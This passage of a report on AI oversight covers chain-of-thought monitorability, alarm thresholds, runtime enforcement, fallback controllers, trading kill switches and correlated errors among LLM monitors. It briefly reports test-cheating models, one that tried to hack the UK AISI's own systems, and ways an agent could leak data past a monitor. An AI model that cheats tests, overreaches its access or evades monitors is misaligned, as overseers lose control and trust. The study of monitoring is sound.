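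Results for earlier models were more favourable. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that supplied many of the tests OpenAI used on Astra, found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that monitors did better with the chain of thought than with actions alone. The study also bears on the Etzionis' question of whether a guardian must be as clever as the system it supervises. A weaker model got better at monitoring a stronger one when it had more computing time, especially if it could read the chain of thought. The bank could therefore use a cheaper monitor and give it more computing time, but this would probably work less well with an agent that writes out little of its reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

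UK AISI uses an AI monitor to look for models that cheat in its tests. The institute adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and compared its verdicts with cases of cheating that staff had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. In the most striking case, a setup error had made a hacking test impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This triggered an ordinary security alert, which is a good reason to keep simpler monitors running alongside AI ones.

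Developers may also be able to restore some of the monitorability they have lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its own output. This training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice in fooling one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning they or others had made less informative, for example by compressing it, and monitorability improved in all three. Nobody knows yet whether it would work on a model like Astra, which can solve many problems without writing anything. Reasoning that predicts what an agent will do doesn't necessarily reveal why, since an agent could write "I will now refuse this application" every time without ever mentioning the postcode.

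## From alarm to action: thresholds, review and the power to stop a system

When violations are rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, 100 of which are violations. The monitor catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other decisions. It raises 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

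A second check on the flagged decisions removes most of the false alarms. If it catches 90% of the violations that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about 285 alarms remain, 86 of them real. These figures hold only if the two checks err independently, and checks that rely on the same data often don't. The second check also dismisses some violations that the first one caught, so the two together miss 14 instead of 5.

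### What each threshold costs

Many monitors score each decision and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen. Suppose the scores of proper decisions and of violations each follow a bell curve, and the two curves are spaced so that one threshold produces the error rates above. The table shows what would happen at other thresholds if each alarm took a reviewer 15 minutes.

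| Share of proper decisions flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 12,500 |
| 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 2,520 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 270 |
| 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 37% | 40 |
| 1%, then the second check | 14 | 200 | 30% | 71 |

Moving from 0.01% to 0.1% catches 21 more violations, each requiring about 11 hours of review. The next step catches 14 more at about 160 hours each, and the last catches 4 more at 2,500 hours each. At €40 an hour, each of those four costs €100,000 to find. That may be worth paying to prevent a fatal overdose, but hardly to find a loan slightly above the cap.

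Whether reviewers can manage the workload depends on how fast decisions arrive. The bank handles 2,000 applications a day, so it takes 500 days to make a million decisions. At the 1% threshold, it gets about 20 alarms a day. One officer can read these in five hours and will find a real violation about every five days. These figures don't account for how well people stay attentive in such a job. A company whose AI agents take a million steps a day would need 315 full-time reviewers to handle the same monitor's alarms, or nine if it added the second check.

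The number of alarms is also a poor sign of trouble. If violations rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the first monitor would raise 10,940 alarms instead of 10,094. A manager watching the total would probably ignore an 8% increase. The number of alarms left after the second check would rise from 285 to about 1,055.

If an alarm automatically blocks a decision, false alarms harm people outside the bank. The first monitor would block about 105 proper decisions for every violation it stops, so blocking makes sense only if a violation does more than about 105 times as much harm as a wrongful block. After the second check, the ratio is about 2.3. The bank can also set two thresholds. It might immediately hold the 160 loans above the stricter one and have officers review the next 920 alarms without delaying those loans.

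### Stopping, suppressing, inserting and editing

A monitor with enforcement power acts before a breach happens. Cassar distinguishes this from runtime adaptation, where the monitor acts after the breach to limit the damage, for example by lowering a bank's lending limit for the rest of the day.

The simplest form of enforcement is to shut the system down. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it checks each step just before the system takes it and can only allow the step or end the run. The answer is safety rules at most, for three reasons:

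1. The monitor has one run in front of it, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares different runs.
2. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't let a breach through in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

In Schneider's standard example, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. At the bank, this rule could apply to an AI agent that reads customer files. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the agent reads a file, and from then on it ends the run if the agent tries to send a message. Schneider warns that somebody has to identify every way of sending a message, including the obscure ones. An AI agent has many, since it could also leave the data in a shared folder or hide them in a web address it requests.

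Shutting a system down also can't make it do something it is required to do. Suppose a borrower has repaid a mortgage and the bank must now release its claim on the house. A monitor can block every other action until the bank releases the claim, but the bank can respond by doing nothing.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, therefore studied monitors that can also suppress an action, insert one, or do both, which they call editing. They required that everything that gets past the monitor obey the rule (*soundness*) and that a run that already obeyed the rule keep its meaning (*transparency*).

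The extra powers turn out to add nothing if the monitor has to pass on each proper action before it looks at the next one, and if the system might take any actions in any order. All four kinds of monitor then enforce exactly the safety rules. The powers become useful when the monitor may delay or alter actions without changing what they amount to, as in examples from the paper:

| Power | Example | Why it is harmless if the run was proper |
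|---|---|---|
| Stop | end the run at a forbidden file access | a proper run never gets there |
| Suppress | drop a login without authentication | a proper user logs in with authentication afterwards anyway |
| Insert | show a cable-car passenger's ticket to the driver before boarding | showing a ticket twice does no damage |
| Edit | hold back the taking of apples until the buyer pays, then release both | the same sale happens slightly later |

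For payouts, the bank could use an editing monitor that holds each payment until the signed contract arrives, then releases it. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an editing monitor can enforce any rule about finite runs by holding everything back until the run so far obeys the rule. But the proof assumes that the monitor can hold back every action and that nobody outside is waiting for a response.

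### Actions that the monitor can't block

Email shows where that assumption fails. As Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, recount, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. They sort actions into four kinds, which at the bank might look like this:

- **Controllable:** the monitor can block the action or perform it itself, such as writing to an internal file.
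- **Suppressible:** it can block the action but not perform it. A monitor without the bank's signing key can stop a payment but can't make one.
- **Insertable:** it can add the action but not remove it, such as a delay before the next decision.
- **Observable:** it can only watch, as when a customer files an appeal or a day passes.

The 30-day deadline for appeals is a safety rule, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the system, because the breach is complete when the thirtieth day ends, and no monitor can prevent that. Schneider had already noticed this problem. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned it into an exact condition by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Roughly, a monitor that works by stopping the system can enforce a rule only if every breach is completed by an action the monitor can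 prevent.

They compare two rules. The first forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or make time pass faster, but it can enforce the rule by blocking logins until enough time has passed. The second requires the system to deliver something within three units of a request. If three units pass without a delivery, the system hasn't yet broken the rule, but it will at the next tick of the clock. Shutting the system down at that point would only guarantee that the delivery never comes.

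A monitor that can perform actions has more options. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet et al., 2024) applies this idea to European data protection law. The way engineers connect its enforcer to a system determines which actions the enforcer can cause and which it can suppress. An automatic reply on day 30 would satisfy the wording of the appeals rule but not its purpose. The bank's monitor would do more good by moving the appeal to the top of an officer's list on day 20, which would make an answer likely but not certain.

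Information from outside causes a similar problem. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues point out in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) that a monitor attached to a system has little control over what others send to that system. The monitor can close the channel, or supply a default if nothing arrives, but it doesn't choose the content. The bank's monitor can refuse an application that doesn't state an income, but it can't make the applicant in decision 2 tell the truth.

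### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers who build aircraft and robots can rarely just shut the system down, so they give the monitor a backup to switch to. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that a program called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

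The general form of this arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*. It has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar division in the Boeing 777, where a complex controller normally flies the aircraft and a second one, based on the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design. Engineers have also used Simplex in pacemakers, according to *S3A* (2012).

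The difficult part is knowing when to switch, because waiting until the system reaches a safety limit is too late. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates *admissible* states, which break no safety limit, from *recoverable* ones, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. A car driving towards a wall at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. At 40 metres from the wall it hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no controller can prevent a crash. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car travels 3 metres between checks, so the module has to start braking about 60 metres from the wall.

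The safety argument doesn't depend on the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying safety therefore gets no harder as that controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the work when they change the controller. This is the strongest technical support for the Etzionis' circuit breaker, although the method requires a reliable model of the physics. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the baseline controller is safe. In their simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

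The reserve controller also has to survive whatever disabled the main one. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) put their enforcers on separate hardware without internet or USB access, and tested them on a simulated water-treatment system whose controllers were infected with five kinds of malware. The enforcers could correct or suppress bad commands and issue their own. But the researchers assumed that the sensor readings could be trusted, so the enforcers have the same weak point as the bank's monitor.

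### Shields that overturn single decisions

A *shield* is a monitor that corrects individual decisions and otherwise leaves the system alone. *Fairness Shields* (2024) applies the idea to group fairness. The shield must meet a fairness target at set intervals, but each change to a decision is penalized, so it changes as few as it can.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, explain the mechanism with an example of two companies that bid equally for advertising space, so each should get between 40% and 60% of the slots. After 100 slots, company A has had 40. If company B won the next slot, A's share would fall to 40/101, just under the limit. A simple shield, which does nothing for a long time and then takes complete control, therefore gives the slot to A.

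Their alternative intervenes at random, with a probability that grows as the share moves away from the target. One formula of the kind they allow is

*ζ*(*x*) = 4(*x* − 0.5)²,

where *x* is A's share so far. At a share of 45%, the shield overturns 1% of the decisions that go against A, at 40% it overturns 4%, and at 30% it overturns 16%. The paper proves that shields of this type can keep the running share within its limits with high probability and also bring it to the target in the long run, which earlier fairness shields didn't guarantee.

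This seems fine for advertisements, because no single slot matters much. The method is harder to defend for loans, which the paper also mentions. An applicant could get or be refused a loan because of who happened to apply earlier. If the shield turns an approval into a refusal, the bank has to record a reason, and the true reason has nothing to do with the applicant. If it turns a refusal into an approval, it may give the loan to someone who can't repay. The bank could reduce the damage by penalizing the shield more for overturning decisions about which the model was confident, or by letting the shield send cases to an officer instead of deciding them. But fixing the model and reopening past refusals would probably be fairer than changing the next applicant's decision to make up for earlier ones.

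### What counts as a safe fallback

Hobbs and colleagues list fallbacks for different vehicles. A car can stop, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Each can stay in that state for some time while people work out what went wrong, but a loan system has no obvious equivalent.

Refusing everyone protects the bank's money, but an applicant who needs an answer by Friday may lose the house. Approving everyone is worse. The best candidate for a fallback is to leave applications open and pass them to credit officers, which works only while there are enough officers. Suppose the bank has ten officers who each handle 32 applications a day, and applicants can wait ten days. The officers can clear 3,200 applications in that time. If the bank switches the system off, 2,000 applications arrive every day and the officers handle 320, so the queue grows by 1,680 a day and passes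 3,200 before the end of the second day. After that, new applicants will wait more than ten days unless the system is switched back on. In Simplex terms, the bank is still in an admissible state but is leaving the recoverable states.

A simple scorecard could serve as the baseline controller. If it safely decided half of the applications using only verified income, existing debts and loan size, the queue would take almost five days to reach the same length. The scorecard would be less accurate than the model and would need its own test for discrimination. The bank would also have to keep it up to date during the years when nobody uses it.

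The right fallback for a program that controls a hospital pump can depend on the drug. If the pump gives morphine, stopping it is usually safer, because pain is less dangerous than an overdose, which can stop the patient's breathing. If the pump gives a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure, stopping it can kill within minutes, so it should continue at the last rate a doctor confirmed while an alarm calls a nurse. A single button that stopped every pump would therefore be dangerous. When a hospital's records system halts, staff need recent printouts and enough practice to work from them.

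AI agents need a different kind of fallback, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. The editing monitor can help by collecting the agent's changes and either applying them together at the end or discarding them all. This doesn't work for messages the agent has already sent.

Someone must also decide when the main system may resume. Hobbs and colleagues call a monitor *unlatched* if it hands back control as soon as the warning sign disappears, and *latched* if it waits for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. If the bank stops lending because approvals have jumped from 60% to 95%, the high approval rate disappears too, and an unlatched monitor could restart the faulty model straight away. A latched monitor is clearly better in this case, even though a false alarm would stop lending for longer.

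### Trading: limits, kill switches and halts

Stock markets have tested these ideas more thoroughly than any lender. Fitsilis noted in 2019 that they were also one of the few areas where legislators had written provisions specifically for algorithms. US and European rules include three main controls.

| Control | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | brokers must block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes | firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages |
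| Kill switch | the main rule on brokers' market access doesn't name one, but exchanges offer them | firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once |
| Trading halts | all shares pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, and again at 13%; at 20% trading ends for the day | each exchange must be able to halt or restrict trading after a sharp price movement; no single halt covers the whole EU |

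The US adopted its broker rule in November 2010 and the current thresholds for market-wide halts in 2012. The European requirements come from the MiFID II directive and a 2017 regulation, which also requires alerts to reach a firm's monitoring staff within five seconds.

Much of this followed the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. On an already nervous day, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute and took no account of price or time. As other algorithms passed the contracts rapidly back and forth, volume rose and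 the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same investor had needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using methods that did consider price and time. (The cause remains disputed, and in 2015 US authorities also accused a trader near London of contributing with orders he never meant to fill.)

At 2:45:28 in the afternoon, the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The market-wide circuit breaker never triggered. Its lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9% at its lowest point. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have halted trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30.

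Many trading firms had their own stops, which paused their systems when prices moved too sharply. This was sensible for each firm, since a sudden movement might mean its data were wrong. But when many firms paused at once, buyers disappeared from the market for individual shares. Some orders then met only placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and shares changed hands for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. The five-second pause worked because it stopped everyone in that market together, whereas the firms' separate stops left the remaining sellers with almost nobody to trade with.

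Knight Capital, a large American broker, had the opposite problem two years later, when nothing stopped its system. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, that server started running a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes and made over 4 million trades. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion it had sold without owning, and it lost more than $460 million.

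Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected the account to any automatic control on its total exposure. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they would have passed that limit in about one second. The broker rule had been in force for a year, and Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under it.

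The attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began running the old function too. Knight had no adequate procedure for this kind of incident, so its technicians searched for the fault while the system continued to trade. Shutting the system off first would have been crude but much cheaper. The firm would still have held the shares it had already bought, because a kill switch cancels orders but doesn't reverse trades.

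In a later case, automatic limits did far more than warnings to contain a trader's mistake. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to the British regulators, who fined the bank in 2024, the trader could dismiss the 711 warning messages without reading them all. Automatic limits then blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Neither the warnings nor the limits should have let an order of that size through.

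### The harm of a wrongful stop

Unnecessary interventions can also do harm, so Knight alone does not show that monitors should stop systems more readily. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and then it would prevent no collisions.

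The designers therefore measured which interventions pilots would regard as unnecessary. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the program should wait until an aircraft had less than 1.5 seconds left before it would be too late to recover. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the program off, and it doesn't intervene during landing or when a system it relies on has failed. Lift doors can have a much lower threshold, since a door that reopens for no reason delays people by a few seconds and they can usually take the stairs.

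Stricter rules bring the same problem. Schneider notes that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule than necessary also enforces the original one, and that the most extreme such rule forbids everything. If the bank lowered its cap from five times income to three, it would make no loans above five times income, but it would also turn away many people who could afford to borrow four times their income.

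Adding monitors can also increase wrongful stops. The second check at the start of this section helped because a decision was blocked only if it failed both checks. If a bank instead lets each check block a loan by itself, the two together catch 99.5% of violations, again assuming independent errors, but they also block about 29,800 of every million proper decisions, up from 200.

Wrongful stops are rarely spread evenly. A monitor that compares declared income with tax records will probably flag self-employed people and those who have just changed jobs more often than employees with a steady salary. If the monitor only delays a payment for a day, most of them will hardly notice. If it refuses the loan, the bank has built a second lending model with its own bias, and should measure approval rates both before and after the monitor acts. People who want to stop a system can also exploit its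 monitor. Anyone who knows that the bank halts lending after an unusual number of applications could stop its lending for the day by submitting a few thousand fake ones.

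## When several layers fail together

A bank whose monitor misses some violations can add more checks. If it has three checks that each miss 10% of violations, and they err independently, all three will miss the same violation 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%), or about one unlawful loan in 1,000. This is the main argument for layers, and it appeals because three mediocre checks are usually cheaper than one excellent check.

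Multiplying the miss rates works only if a miss by one check does not make a miss by the others more likely. Two-stage screening of alarms depends on the same assumption. Suppose instead that all three checks miss the same 50 of the 1,000 loans, for example because they all rely on declared income and these applicants overstated it, as in decision 2. Each check still misses 100 loans in total, so its own test results look the same as before. But all three miss almost no loans beyond those 50, so the joint miss rate is about 5%, fifty times higher than before. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would leave the rate at about 5%.

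Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two language models that both accept a false claim. It holds for any two checks. If their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of violations that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the effect of shared errors. With miss rates of 10%, the terms are 1% and *ρ* × 9%, so even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate.

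### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. In their 1986 experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

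Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests.

Some programmers had independently arrived at the same misunderstanding. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves common misconceptions. The second possibility is a problem for a bank that tests each monitor before using it, because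 the errors that remain may be the ones the monitors share.

Having several versions still helped. The published counts imply that, on average, a single version failed on about 700 of the million tests, while at least two out of three randomly chosen versions failed on about 37. A vote among three would therefore have cut failures about 19-fold, if every such case counts as a failed vote. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

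The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not apply to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two defended their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

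### Language models that make the same mistakes

A bank's monitors may fail on the same loans even if they come from different AI companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 13% and 33%. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If a bank chooses the most accurate models as its monitors, their errors may therefore be the most similar.

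These figures show how often models agree when both are wrong, but how often both are wrong matters more for layers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how far models' answers coincide beyond what their accuracy explains. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If their answers actually coincide on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, although the researchers compared only models from different developers.

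Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A monitor from the same family as the bank's agent might be lenient in the same way. The study can't prove that similarity causes the leniency, because that would require making a model less similar without making it worse.

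In 2026, researchers measured how often whole panels fail. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes,

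*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. However many judges with that correlation one added, they would never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli counts as correct whatever most of 100 people answered, so some of the "errors" are on questions where people disagree too.

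In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges provided only about two effective votes when the researchers counted right and wrong answers. The figure was up to 6.5 when they measured how much the judges varied in their departures from the full range of human answers. In mathematics, where answers are less open to dispute, Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%).

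If any check can raise an alarm by itself, layered checks can catch much more than a majority vote would, because a violation gets through only when every check misses it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Letting any check raise an alarm also means that the false alarms of all the checks accumulate.

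### Where the dependence comes from

Language models learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same misconceptions. If the law on affordable lending changes after three monitors have finished training, all three may apply the old rule. Researchers don't yet know how much of the shared error comes from training data. Hard questions also make models fail together. But in Kohli's three data sets, difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved.

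Models from the same company tend to make more similar errors. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, other things being equal, and a shared basic design added 7.6 points. Customers can't always tell when they are buying similar models. A model sold by Google and one sold by another company, Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A bank that bought both as monitors would overestimate how independent they were.

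Similar models at different banks can also harm applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of them were probably unsuited to the job, since all the employers used the same job description. But if the models wrongly rank the same applicants low, applying elsewhere won't help those people, and the same could happen with loans.

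When several monitors read the same log, even very different models miss the same problems because of what the log leaves out. In tests of payment approval, Zanolini (2026) found that monitors reading the same record could go wrong together. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* recommends counting independent sources instead of votes.

### A supervisor with a reason to keep quiet

Sometimes a checker finds the violation but doesn't report it. Jean Tirole modelled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner hires a worker to do a job and a supervisor to report on the worker. The worker knows whether the job is easy and, if it is, wants to hide this to collect generous pay for little effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy. They can't forge this proof, but they can conceal it by claiming to have found nothing. The worker can therefore offer the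 supervisor a share of the gains for concealing it.

The owner can prevent this deal by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the worker would pay for silence. In an AI evaluation, the regulator corresponds to the owner, the developer to the worker, and the evaluator to the supervisor. Suppose the evaluator finds that a loan model discriminates, and that fixing it would cost the developer €2 million. The developer has to disguise any favour, so each euro it spends is worth only 50 cents to the evaluator. The regulator would have to make reporting worth at least €1 million to the evaluator, through a reward or the threat of a penalty. It could reduce this sum by making favours harder to disguise or by lowering what the developer stands to lose.

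In later models, the cost of preventing collusion depends on what the supervisor can prove. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, finds no extra cost when the supervisor monitors effort and the reports are verifiable. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003), in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, show that even unverifiable reports can be valuable if the two colluding parties don't have the same information. Regulators should still prefer tests that someone else can repeat, because an evaluator who only offers the opinion that a model is "reasonably safe" can slant that opinion with little risk of being caught.

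A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can get lenient treatment without offering a bribe, because the evaluator will want the next contract. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) describes auditors in this position as "lenient for re-selection". A developer's own testers, its internal auditors and an evaluator it pays may use different methods and data, but all have something to lose if they delay a release. They may work as three layers when a fault is easy to fix, but as little more than one when it would stop the release.

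### Do different methods, data and auditors help?

Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple probes to read from models' internal activations whether a claim was true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. The probes made fewer joint errors than the models' written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. For two checks that each miss 10% of violations, the same drop in correlation would lower the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. The bank could achieve about as much by reducing each check's miss rate to 8% without changing the correlation.

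It seems better to choose models for how their errors differ than for who made them. Li and colleagues replaced at most two judges in a panel, usually swapping strong but redundant models for weaker ones that erred differently. This made the panels 25% to 56% more diverse by the study's measure and slightly more accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, but at most 4.3 fewer per 100 questions. Asking the same model again adds very little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) roughly estimates that the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

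A different kind of check would probably help more than a fourth language model. A database query can't pick up a misconception from public text, and if it reads income from tax records, it also catches decision 2. The bank should still find out where each record comes from, because an employer could report the same false salary to the tax office and on the applicant's payslip, and both records would then come from a single source.

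Human reviewers can also make the layers' errors less alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A credit officer who reads the monitor's verdict before looking at the file judges it less independently.

Overseers have different interests only if different parties employ or pay them. Stein and colleagues compared audits in nine industries, mostly in the United States, and distinguished four types of auditor.

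| Auditor | Main incentive | Resources and access |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | public scrutiny | inflexible resources, but legal powers of access |
| Private firm appointed by a public body | good work, to be appointed again | specialised experts, but slow tendering |
| Private firm chosen by the developer | leniency, to be hired again | flexible, with specialised experts |
| The developer's own auditors | the developer's interests | direct access and knowledge of the product |

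Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that require access to more than a model's outputs. Private firms under public oversight could handle tests that need only the outputs, as well as audits of governance and security. Large jurisdictions such as the EU might need hundreds of public staff for this. However, their study compared how industries organise audits and did not measure how many faults each arrangement finds.

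Better evidence on incentives comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. They randomly assigned auditors to polluting factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Changing who pays an evaluator would not remove the blind spots it shares with the developer, though. A public evaluator that uses the developer's test questions and AI judge will probably miss many of the same faults.

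### Measuring dependence

The bank can measure how far the checks' failures depend on each other by recording which violations each check misses. It could plant 1,000 known violations among test applications, run all three checks on them and count how many get past all three. If the checks failed independently, the bank would expect one, so a count of 50 would reveal the blind spot.

Comparing the checks two at a time isn't enough, as Chen proves for groups of three or more models. Suppose each of three checks misses 100 of the planted violations, and each pair has 40 misses in common. If every pair shares the same 40, all three checks miss those 40, but if each pair shares a different 40, no violation gets past all three. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

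Even if no planted violation got past all three checks, the bank could conclude with 95% confidence only that the joint miss rate is below about 0.3%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted violations. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at the reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. The bank also plants only violations that its staff can think of, so the test would not reveal a kind of violation that the staff overlook and the checks miss.

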